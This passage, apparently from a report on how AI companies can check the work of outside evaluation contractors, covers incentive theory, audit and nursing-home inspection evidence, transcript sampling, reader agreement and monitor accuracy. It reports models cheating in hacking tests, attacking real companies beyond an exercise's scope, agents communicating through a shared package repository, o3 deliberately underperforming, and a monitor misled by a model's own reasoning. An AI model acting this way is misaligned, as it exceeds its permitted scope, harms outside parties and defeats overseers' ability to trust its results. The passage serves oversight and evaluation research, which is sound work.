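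In the version that fits an evaluation contractor, t₁ is effort on speed and t₂ is effort on care. The principal gains B(t₁, t₂) from the work, and the effort costs the contractor C(t₁, t₂). The principal observes only a noisy measure of speed, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ₁². The principal pays a fixed fee plus a bonus of α₁ per unit of measured speed. The contractor's risk aversion is r.

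If care were not a factor, the best bonus rate would be B₁ / (1 + rσ₁²C₁₁), where B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more speed and C₁₁ is how steeply the cost of speed rises. The principal should pay a higher rate when speed is valuable and a lower one when the measure is noisy, because a bonus based on a noisy measure exposes the contractor to risk, and the contractor will want to be compensated for it.

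Once unmeasured care enters the model, the best rate becomes

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₂ is the value of a little more care, and C₂₂ is how steeply the cost of care rises. The important term is C₁₂, which is how much effort on speed raises the cost of care. When the same few specialists have to do both, C₁₂ is positive, so each extra unit of effort on speed reduces care by C₁₂/C₂₂ units. The formula subtracts the value of that lost care from the value of the speed gained.

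For example, suppose C₁₁ and C₂₂ equal 1, C₁₂ equals 0.5, and r is zero, so that risk plays no part. Each unit of effort added to speed then takes half a unit from care. If extra speed is worth 1 to the principal and care is worth nothing, the best bonus rate is 1. The rate falls to 0.5 if care is worth as much as speed, and to zero if care is worth twice as much. If care is worth more than that, the principal does best by penalising speed, even though it values early results and can measure speed perfectly.

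Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed fee with no bonus can be best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The builder can move effort freely between the two, so any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort to punctuality and makes the job worthless. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to favour either and will divide their time as the homeowner asks.

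This depends on the builder doing some honest work without a bonus, which seems a fair assumption for most AI evaluators, since many chose the work because they worry about AI. But a fixed fee is harder to arrange in practice than in the model. A contractor that receives no bonus, or no fee at all, may still want the next engagement, and a principal that renews contracts with whoever delivers fastest is still rewarding speed.

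In the model, the principal has two alternatives to the fixed fee. The first is to find a way to measure care, which makes it safer to reward speed as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories paying by the piece often monitor quality closely. The second is to divide the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one party and the rest to another. An AI company could pay one firm by volume to run the tests and another a fixed fee to read the transcripts, although the readers would then depend on an environment they did not build.

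Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, analyses a related problem, in which a contract rewards a measure that differs from the principal's goal. Such contracts generally misdirect effort even if the agent doesn't mind risk, and how badly depends on how the measure relates to the goal. Suppose a contractor earns a bonus for each problem found. An extra day might turn up five trivial faults in one engagement, or rule out a dangerous fault in another. The contractor often knows which engagement is which, and the bonus pays it to spend the day finding the trivial faults. Counting more accurately does not help, because the principal's goal is not to maximise the number of problems found.

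In a review of the field, Prendergast (1999) wrote that theory predicts little formula-based pay in complex jobs, where people have many ways to shift their effort. A manager's judgement can partly take the place of a formula. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994) shows that judgement and objective measures can also reinforce each other. Better objective measures make the working relationship more valuable, so the firm has less reason to break an informal promise to reward good work. In some circumstances, the firm should then give judgement more weight.

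### Audit metrics against inspectors' findings

In financial auditing, metrics have been tested against close examination of the same work. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, select individual audits and spend about a week on each. They record a deficiency if the auditor did too little work to support its opinion. Audit firms also inspect their own audits.

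*Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* (Aobdia, 2019) compared both kinds of inspection with fifteen measures that academics use to judge audit quality. Three of the measures were associated with both: whether the company later restated (corrected) its accounts, whether its profits came in at or just above zero, and the audit fee. Seven were associated with only one kind of inspection and five with neither. Aobdia reasonably concludes that academics and practitioners share common ground on what a poor audit looks like, but a principal that had picked one of the fifteen measures at random would have had a one in three chance of picking one associated with neither kind of inspection.

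*The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, an earlier draft by Aobdia, better shows how much the measures reveal about a single audit. It used 3,997 audits from 2003 to 2012, of which the PCAOB's inspectors had found 27% deficient. Audits of financial statements that were later restated were 11 percentage points more likely to have been found deficient. But together, the public measures explained only 6% to 15% of the variation in inspectors' findings. These figures may understate the measures' value, because inspectors choose riskier audits and look only at certain parts of them.

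Auditors issue a going-concern opinion when they doubt that a company will survive, and researchers had treated this willingness to deliver bad news as a sign of good work. In Aobdia's draft, however, audits with such a warning were more likely to be deficient. The auditors may have done less work because they felt the warning protected them from lawsuits, although failing companies also tend to keep poor accounts. A principal might make the same mistake by treating the many caveats in an AI evaluator's report as a sign of careful work, since an evaluator can also add caveats instead of doing that work.

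Audits look much better when judged by restatements, the closest thing auditing has to an outcome measure, than by inspections. According to figures from the auditors' trade body published by NACD, an association of company directors, inspectors found 1,451 of 4,668 audits deficient between 2009 and 2022, or 31%. Only 37, under 1%, led to a major restatement. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) also finds that major restatements are rare and have become rarer, and concludes that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. It contrasts this with a 46% deficiency rate that the PCAOB's chair had called "unacceptably high".

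Inspectors may be objecting to work that was good enough, but a low restatement rate would not show this, because a restatement requires the company to have made a serious error, the auditor to have missed it and somebody to have found it later. An auditor that did almost nothing would have a clean record as long as its clients kept honest books. An AI evaluator that did almost nothing would also have a clean record if the models it tested happened to be sound, so a low rate of later trouble is poor evidence of careful testing.

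The PCAOB still tried to make audit firms publish metrics. Its *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) required figures in eight areas: partner and manager involvement, workload, training hours, experience in general, experience in the client's industry, staff retention, the timing of audit hours, and restatements. Only restatements measure a result, while the others describe who did the work and under what pressure. After comments, the board had dropped four other areas from its proposal, including firms' internal monitoring and the link between quality ratings and pay. Those two would have shown more about how firms treat careful work.

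The PCAOB avoided the term "audit quality indicators" for its list of metrics because due care and professional scepticism cannot be measured directly. It expected the metrics to be most useful for showing whether a firm or audit was unusual. This is a sensible way to use metrics for AI evaluators too. If one contractor's staff read three times as many transcripts per hour as another's, the difference does not prove that either is doing poor work, but it gives the principal a reason to investigate.

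The audit profession opposed the rule. In a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve it, the trade body CAQ (2025) argued that the metrics would not protect investors and that the PCAOB had not analysed the economics properly. The PCAOB withdrew the rule on 11 February 2025 (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting*, 2025), so nobody learned whether the metrics would have helped. *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 one board member was still asking whether the board should formally define audit quality.

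### UK disability assessments and the trouble with appeals

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays contractors to assess people who claim Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. A health professional writes a report on the claimant, and the DWP then decides the claim. The DWP has two sets of figures relevant to the contractors' work: its own grades for their reports and the results of appeals.

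Each month the DWP audits a random sample of each contractor's reports, according to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*. The grades are "acceptable", "unacceptable" and two in between, for reports that need amendment or show that the assessor has something to learn. The contracts allowed at most 3% of reports to be unacceptable, and JUSTICE found that neither contractor met its targets in any rolling three-month period up to the end of 2017. The DWP did not pay for the share of unacceptable reports above 3%, according to a department statement quoted by the Black Triangle Campaign.

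The share of PIP assessment reports graded unacceptable at Capita, one of the two contractors, fell from 56.1% in February 2015 to 30.4% a year later. In March 2016 the department changed how it graded reports, and the share fell to 15.8% in a single month, according to Benefits and Work's *Almost 60% of PIP assessment reports found to be unacceptable*. By December it was 3.1%. The Disability News Service reported that Capita and its rival Atos were both at 3.1% for 2021–22, just above the level at which they lost money.

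Capita's share of unacceptable reports halved in the month the grading changed, but its assessors are unlikely to have improved that much so quickly. The later decline may well reflect real improvement, but the unacceptable share alone cannot show how much. The other grades suggest that plenty of work remained mediocre, since a 2022 audit gave 66% of reports the top grade and found that 22% needed amending. Random sampling stopped contractors from choosing which reports the DWP saw, but it did not protect against a change in the grading standard. A principal that grades AI evaluators can guard against this by having its staff regrade some old reports whenever the criteria change.

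Appeals seem to offer an independent check because a tribunal outside the department decides them, but very few decisions, perhaps one in 20, reach a hearing. The share of appeals that claimants win can therefore be much higher than the share of all decisions that are overturned. Claimants won 63% of the appeals on this benefit between July and September 2025, according to Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years*. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) shows that tribunal hearings overturned only 3% of initial decisions made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025.

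The cases that reach a hearing are a selected sample. A claimant first has to think the decision wrong and ask the department to reconsider it. Of those whose reconsideration was completed, 34% appealed. The department then conceded 19% of the appeals before a hearing. The remaining claimants are determined and have strong cases, so 63% greatly overstates how often decisions are wrong. The 3% figure probably understates the error rate, because it leaves out the appeals that the department conceded and everyone who was wrongly refused and gave up. Neither figure includes people who received too much, since they had no reason to appeal.

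Selection also makes appeals a poor way to compare contractors. If claimants in one contractor's region had better access to legal advice, more of them would appeal and win, and that contractor would look worse even if its reports were identical to the others'. The department also changes the numbers when it concedes appeals before a hearing. It conceded 45% of appeals against decisions from its reviews of existing awards, and hearings overturned only 1% of those decisions.

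Even a successful appeal does not prove that the assessor's report was bad. In 2021, 59% of successful claimants won because the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts, 32% because of what they said at the hearing, and 1% because of new written evidence, according to Disability Rights UK's *7 in 10 PIP appeals won on the same evidence*. In the 59%, the assessor may have reasoned badly, or the assessor and the tribunal may have reasonably disagreed.

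AI evaluation has the same selection problem, with the developer in the claimant's place. A developer may contest a finding that its model is dangerous but has little reason to contest a clean report, so disputes will reveal a contractor's false alarms far more often than its misses. Misses are found mainly when an accident prompts someone to look. Ranking Irregular's four clients by incidents reported would have put Anthropic, which published the widest search, in last place.

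## Case-level review: reading individual runs and reports

Some totals a principal receives depend on how someone classified individual runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored the model's attempts to cheat. If those attempts counted as failures, the model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 11.3 hours. If they counted as successes, the figure rose above 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. To judge either number, a principal would need to know which runs METR classed as cheating and read some of them to see whether it agreed.

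### Carrying out a review

The principal first decides whether a case is one run or one claim in the contractor's report. To review a claim, the principal asks for the transcripts behind it and checks whether they support it, much as clinical trial monitors compare reported data with the original medical records (source data verification). This catches false claims but misses problems that the contractor left out of the report, because there is no claim to check. To find those, the principal has to start from the runs and check whether the report accounts for what happened in them.

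It then needs a complete list of the runs. Anthropic's first search for break-ins left out a set of runs that contained the fourth incident. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to this kind of work, with authors from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart CAISI, METR and other organisations. One of its steps for preparing the data is to remove incomplete runs. That makes sense for measuring a model's ability, but a principal checking a contractor should count the incomplete runs and read a few before removing them, since a run may have stopped because something went wrong.

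After drawing a sample, the principal's staff read it against written criteria. The wording of these criteria matters and usually needs a few rounds of testing and revision. When models did unexpectedly badly in hacking exercises, Dubois and colleagues suspected that some were refusing to take part. They searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", which found a few refusals but missed others because models refuse in many ways. They then defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. When they checked the results, they found that some models had abandoned the exercise while claiming it was unsolvable, so they added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal. Staff should cite the passage that supports each judgement so that others can check it.

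Reviewers also need to decide how much of each transcript to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some in full and only the start and end of others, to cover more transcripts. According to Anthropic, in the most aggressive of the runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, the model spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the company. The transcript ended around action 2,070, so a reviewer who stopped halfway would have seen only an ordinary exercise.

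A second reader reviews a share of the cases, including some in which the first reader found nothing. Both record their judgements before discussing them. If they disagree, they can talk it through or ask a third person to decide. Many disagreements come from unclear criteria. When one does, the principal should rewrite the criteria and reread the cases that the change affects.

Finally, the principal sends the contractor the runs it disputes, with the relevant passages, and lets it reply, since the principal's readers make mistakes too. It should also ask the contractor to look for the same error in the runs nobody sampled. If 3 of 100 randomly chosen runs have scoring errors, around 60 runs in a set of 2,000 probably do. The principal should not reveal which runs it will sample next because, as in the financial audits described earlier, people may work harder on the cases they expect to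 be inspected.

### Random samples, targeted samples and reading everything

Suppose that k of a contractor's N runs are bad and the principal reads n of them, chosen at random. Each bad run escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and the principal sees no sign of trouble only if all k escape. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

Anthropic's first search found 6 bad runs among 141,006. Reading 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic would have had to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance and about 55,000 for a 95% chance. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that many of its transcripts are equivalent to dozens of pages. Even at half an hour each, 55,000 transcripts would take one person about 15 years to read.

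That person would probably still miss at least one incident. The six runs belonged to three separate incidents, two of which occurred in only one run each. Reading 55,000 runs gives only about a 13% chance of finding all three. Finding one serious problem in a random sample is therefore a reason to search further, and it gives little indication of how many kinds of problem there are.

Random samples work much better for common behaviour. In AISI's own incident in July 2026, the institute counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts (AISI technical paper, quoted in Willison 2026). If those cases fell in separate attempts, a reviewer who read ten attempts at random would have had a better than 80% chance of finding at least one. A random sample also gives a fair estimate of how often the contractor makes a given error, and the contractor can't prepare for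 it by guessing which runs the principal will choose.

In risk-based sampling, the principal picks the runs most likely to contain a problem. Dubois and colleagues suggest several signs: runs that hit a length limit or produced tool errors, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Some of these signs would have helped with Irregular's tests. The run behind the January incident ended when the model used up its token budget (its allowance of text to read and write), and in at least two of the other incidents the model looked elsewhere after having trouble reaching its intended target. These signs are easier to spot in hindsight, and plenty of harmless runs also hit their limits. The principal still needs some random cases, because a targeted sample can't give a fair error rate for the whole engagement.

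The remaining option is to have software or an AI model read everything and pass the suspicious runs to people. CAISI took this route when it looked for cheating, because it had evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks for staff to read every transcript. If the filter flags F runs, catches each bad run with probability s, and people read m of the flagged runs, the chance that they read at least one bad run is about

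1 − (1 − s·m/F)^k

Suppose a filter flags 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about 1,410, and catches 90% of the bad ones. Reading 1,000 of the flagged runs then gives a 99.8% chance of finding at least one bad run, compared with 4% for reading 1,000 runs without a filter. If the filter catches only half of the bad runs, the chance is still about 93%.

These figures are too generous because they assume that the filter's misses are independent. Four of the six bad runs were similar attacks on the same company, so a filter that missed one of them would probably have missed all four. A 90% filter also has a 47% chance of missing at least one of the six, which matters if the principal needs to know about every bad run.

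People are unlikely to notice those misses, since they read only the runs the filter flags. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reviewing a sample of unflagged runs as well. This is well worth doing, but it can't rule out rare misses. If the principal reads 1,000 unflagged runs and finds nothing, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged runs are bad, but some 400 could still be bad.

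False alarms can also lead reviewers to dismiss real problems. In the example above, people would see well over 200 harmless runs for each bad one, and a reader who has dismissed 200 flags in a row may well dismiss the next. Something similar happened at Anthropic with training environments. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and it found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed valid flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training too long. Anthropic has not said how often this happened, but such mistakes can greatly reduce detection. If a filter catches 90% of bad runs and reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the valid flags, the two stages together catch only about two thirds of the bad runs.

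Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A principal can also have a second person reread a sample of the dismissed flags. This takes much less time than reading unflagged runs, and the sample is much more likely than those runs to contain real problems.

### Do two readers agree?

Two people reading the same 100 transcripts can give the same answer on most of them and still disagree about most of the problems, so their overall agreement rate can be misleading.

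| | Reader B: problem | Reader B: no problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: problem** | 5 | 5 |
| **Reader A: no problem** | 5 | 85 |

The two readers agree on 90 of the 100 cases, but each found ten problems and only five of those are the same. Most of their agreement comes from problems being rare, since two people who usually answer "no problem" will often match by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance would produce, then

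κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Each reader reports a problem in 10% of transcripts, so by chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. If both readers had reported problems in half of the transcripts, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

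Kappa is undefined when both readers clear every transcript, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. A principal that wants to know how consistently its staff recognise rare problems should therefore include plenty of flagged runs in the set that both readers read. For more than two readers, Dubois and colleagues recommend the related measures Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.

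A high kappa shows that readers apply the criteria in the same way, but they can still be wrong. If both take a model's account of its own behaviour at face value, as Anthropic largely did in July, they will agree even when that account is inaccurate.

Agreement also means less if one reader has already seen the other's answer. Someone who knows that the contractor cleared a run may look for reasons to agree or, if they distrust the contractor, to disagree. Dubois and colleagues say that readers should ideally not know what an automated scanner concluded or what result the researcher expects. It also makes sense to withhold the contractor's conclusions until the principal's reader has recorded a judgement.

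The reader still needs context. They can't tell whether a model broke the rules without seeing the rules, and they may mistake an unusual solution for cheating if they don't know the intended one. The contractor should therefore supply the instructions, the scope and the intended solution separately from its findings.

### What transcripts have revealed that scores hid

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reexamined the results of 13 models on part of τ-bench, a widely used test in which a model acts as an airline's customer service agent. A model's score is the number of tasks it solves on all five attempts. Two AI models read the transcripts and judged whether each result deserved a pass, and the researchers then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that contradicted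 the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These two figures imply that models consistently solved under 2% of the faulty tasks, so nearly half of the test consisted of tasks that almost no model could pass, however capable. The corrected score may be somewhat too high, because the researchers built their criteria from tasks that nearly every model failed, which would be more likely to reveal unfair failures than undeserved passes. Even so, a contractor could have run this test carefully and still given the principal a badly wrong result.

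The transcripts also showed a difference that would matter a great deal to an airline choosing between two models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored roughly the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when simulated customers pushed for refunds or upgrades that the policy didn't allow.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found another fault in the same family of tests. The official software included an agent whose worked examples were actual test questions. On two other benchmarks, it found that the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed attempts. A principal that saw only the failure rate might have concluded that the models could not do the work, when many of the failures were at least partly failures to follow instructions.

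Cheating can also inflate scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the exercise. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results to make sure cheating has not inflated them. Asking the models would not have been enough, because they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

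### How accurate AI readers are

AI readers can do very well when the behaviour is easy to define. In the refusal study, Dubois and colleagues had an AI scanner sort 400 samples into four categories, and it matched the human label on 99.0% of them. This is probably close to the best case. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise and were common enough to test, and one researcher supplied the labels. The guide also lists errors that AI readers make elsewhere: they sometimes continue the task instead of grading it, report content that isn't in the transcript, lose track of details in the middle of long transcripts, or favour the output of models similar to themselves. Nobody yet knows how quickly their reliability falls as transcripts get longer.

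Even a 99% accurate reader is hard to use when the behaviour is rare, because a 1% false alarm rate is enough to produce the 1,410 flags in the earlier example. Kirgis and colleagues suggest accepting more false alarms when the aim is to find rare, serious events such as a deleted database, because a person can check each flag and missing an event is the greater danger. If the principal wants to know how common a behaviour is, it has to keep the rates of both false alarms and misses low.

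Misses are also harder to measure. AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples that people had found by hand, but people may overlook the same subtle cases that the monitor misses. AISI therefore treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

The most worrying results come from Anthropic's tests of its own monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. One monitor was the classifier from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, which blocks dangerous actions before a model can take them. Another was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards and is meant to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions.

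| Model in the incident | Actions the Claude Code classifier would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed the incident: flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught it: flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

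The offline monitor failed on Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's own reasoning. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the model's actions, their results and the user's instructions, the monitor flagged about 50% of the same actions, up from about 1%. Reviewers who read a contractor's explanation first could be misled in the same way, though an AI monitor may be easier to persuade than an experienced person.

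Removing the reasoning every time would be a mistake. With the internal research model, the monitor depended on the model's written reasoning to identify the harm, which was hard to see from the actions alone. A principal should probably run its AI reader twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person look at the runs where the two results differ.

Anthropic also tested the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for hacking. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet. This supports Irregular's complaint that ordinary monitors flag most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test. A monitor for such tests has to account for the scope of the exercise. The blocking monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had designed them for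 this kind of failure, so their performance on other kinds is uncertain.

Kirgis and colleagues anticipate the objection that using AI to read transcripts brings back the problems it is supposed to solve. They answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that an imperfect reader is still valuable and costs less than extra runs. This argument holds up well for the τ-bench faults, which the researchers could confirm by hand. It is weaker when the transcript makes a persuasive case for the wrong conclusion, as the Mythos 5 transcript did.

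### What reading cases cannot show

Even a careful reading of transcripts covers only the tests that the contractor ran. Anthropic says that before the incidents it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. No sample of the existing transcripts would have shown how a model behaves in that situation. To find such gaps, the principal has to compare the scenarios in the test plan with the risks it is worried about, which it can do before the first run.

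A transcript can also leave out part of what happened. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 decides when to write out its reasoning, and it rarely did so for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. Effects outside the test environment may not appear either. AISI discovered its July incident through security monitoring, not by reading transcripts, so the principal should ask for network logs along with the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledged that both it and Irregular could have reviewed either kind of record more thoroughly.

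Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to draw out what a model can do, is harder to spot. A failed run looks much the same whether the model lacked the ability or the contractor gave it poor tools, a confusing prompt or too little time. Models may also fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a good result would count against it. A reader could catch this only because the model had written it down.

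The token budget alone can change the result a great deal. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in a set of hacking tests were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model could complete one simulated attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the length of tasks the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

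*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study that Irregular worked on, also found that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. Large budgets may be difficult to fit into Irregular's short turnaround, which is as much the principal's problem as the contractor's. The principal can at least identify failed runs that ended at their limit and ask the contractor to repeat some with a larger budget. AISI tests models at several budgets and checks whether larger ones still let them solve harder tasks. If results are still improving at the largest budget, the reported score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

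## Joint inspection: examining the work together with the contractor

Transcripts record past runs. A principal that examines the work alongside the contractor can catch some faults before the first run and see how the contractor reaches its findings. It can check the set-up with the contractor, watch the contractor work, or run the evaluation jointly. This section also covers parallel re-inspection, in which the principal repeats the work separately, because it has produced some of the best evidence on what inspectors miss.

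### Checking the set-up before the first run

The principal and the contractor first write down which addresses the model should be able to reach, what permissions, files, tools and token budget it should have, and what counts as success. The contractor then starts one copy of the environment exactly as the model will receive it, and someone from the principal checks from inside that it matches the description. They try to reach outside websites, open every file the instructions mention, and give the scorer a right answer, a wrong answer and a right answer obtained by cheating. They repeat the check whenever the configuration changes.

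If a fault is present in every run, as Irregular's open internet connection was, inspecting one environment is enough to reveal it. Even if the fault affects only some environments, finding it by inspection takes far fewer cases than finding it by reading transcripts. Suppose one environment in ten has an open connection, and a model misuses that connection in one of every 1,000 runs there. Inspecting 29 environments at random gives a 95% chance of finding an open connection. For the same chance of finding a single misuse, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts.

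Some faults are easy to find this way. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking task whose instructions mentioned a file named "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py". The mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail, and anyone who had tried to open the file would have noticed it.

Other faults take more imagination to find. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a package repository, which OpenAI provided so they could install software. A tester who tried only outside websites would have missed this. It therefore makes sense to start two copies of an environment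 at once and check whether either can leave a trace the other can read.

The check should also establish that the task is possible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. Proving that a hacking task has a solution can take expertise, so a principal may only be able to do this for a sample of tasks.

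### Watching the contractor at work

The principal can send an observer to sit with the contractor's staff while they launch runs, read transcripts and decide what to report. The best record of how well this works comes from US nursing homes. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) contracts with state agencies to inspect homes that receive federal money. Each year it must check the inspections of at least 5% of the homes in each state. In most of these checks, federal inspectors accompany the state team and rate its work in six areas.

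*Nursing Homes* (2008), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, covers 4,023 inspections between 2002 and 2007 in which federal inspectors accompanied state teams. The federal inspectors rated 7.7% of the state teams below satisfactory at investigating and 9.2% below satisfactory at deciding whether the evidence amounted to a violation. Separate ratings show which step is weak. An AI contractor's staff might notice every odd passage in a transcript and then persuade themselves not to report it, and the finished report would not show this. GAO also credits accompanied inspections with giving state teams faster feedback and identifying what training they need.

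The obvious weakness of joint inspection is that people behave differently when watched. GAO warns that state inspectors may work more attentively than usual when observed, so the ratings may not reflect their typical performance. An AI contractor's staff would probably also read more slowly with a client in the room. The principal can test for this by comparing how often the staff flag problems in watched and unwatched sessions. If they flag problems twice as often when watched, and the transcripts are similar, the principal should have the transcripts from the unwatched sessions read again.

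### Repeating the inspection separately

In its other type of check, CMS sends a federal team to inspect a home that a state team has recently inspected. The federal team completes its own inspection before anyone compares the findings. It must then say, for each problem that only it cited, whether the state team should have cited the problem on the evidence available during the state inspection. This matters because some problems are new, such as those involving a resident who arrived after the state inspection.

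CMS carried out 976 of these re-inspections between 2002 and 2007. In 142 of them, or about 15%, the federal team concluded that the state team had missed at least one serious problem, meaning actual harm to a resident or an immediate risk of death or serious injury. In one case, a resident had lost 11% of their weight in six months without a nutritional assessment. The state team had included this resident in its sample but had not cited the problem. In about 70% of re-inspections, the federal team found that the state team had missed a less serious problem.

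The 15% figure is the share of inspections with a serious miss, not the share of serious problems missed. It is quite large given that state teams reported serious problems in only about 18% of homes in 2007. GAO cautions that the re-inspected homes were not a representative sample, so nobody can calculate the state teams' detection rate from these figures.

Re-inspection can also show when an encouraging trend is misleading. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) examined five large states where reports of serious problems had fallen significantly. In 8% to 33% of re-inspections in those states, federal teams found serious problems that state inspectors had missed, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from inspectors finding less. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) reported some improvement in the rate of missed problems, but it was unclear whether the improvement would last.

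The two kinds of check sometimes gave different results for the same state. In Wyoming and South Dakota, a third of the re-inspections found that the state team had missed a serious problem, more than double the national rate. Yet when federal inspectors accompanied teams in those states, they rated no team below satisfactory for investigating or for deciding on violations. Chance could explain some of this, because CMS re-inspected only 12 homes in each state. A state with the national miss rate would have at least four such misses in 12 re-inspections about 8% of the time.

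The ratings from CMS's Denver office, which checked both states, are harder to explain by chance. Its observers accompanied state teams on 140 inspections and gave one below-satisfactory rating for deciding on violations. At the national rate, they would have given about 13. The state teams in the region don't seem to have been unusually good, since re-inspections in its six states found serious misses in 14 of 81 homes, slightly above the national rate. Either the observers were lenient or the teams did much better when watched. A principal that relies on observers should therefore rotate them between contractors and compare their ratings. CMS had the data to investigate such mismatches, but its officials told GAO that they did not plan to.

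Re-inspection takes about as much staff time as the original inspection. In 2007, federal teams spent an average of 12.9 inspector-days on each re-inspection, compared with 12.6 for the state teams, which helps explain why only about a fifth of the federal checks were re-inspections.

A second inspection also misses any error that both teams make. The health department, of which CMS is part, pointed out that if federal and state inspectors misunderstood a rule in the same way, a second inspection would not reveal the mistake. GAO replied that federal teams had consistently found problems the states missed, which suggested that they understood the rules better. This is a good argument that the federal teams were more accurate, but they could still have missed problems.

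An AI principal has an advantage over CMS because transcripts don't change. Nursing home residents move, recover or get worse, so CMS shortened the gap between the state and federal inspections and required the federal team to include at least half of the residents the state team had sampled. In the year before that rule, only 13% of re-inspections met this threshold. A principal can give its own staff the same transcripts the contractor read, without the contractor's findings, so any difference in findings must come from how each side read them.

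If the principal repeats the runs, the model may behave differently the second time. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of runs, and the principal and the contractor each carry out 200 runs and read the transcripts perfectly. Each has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, so there is a 46% chance that only one of them does. The principal would be wrong to treat that difference as evidence of carelessness. It should reread the original transcripts to judge how well the contractor reads, and use fresh runs to check whether the set-up gives consistent results.

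The two teams should also avoid using the same AI model to filter transcripts, since both would then miss the problems that it misses. If their searches are independent, the teams can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems both missed.

### Running the evaluation together

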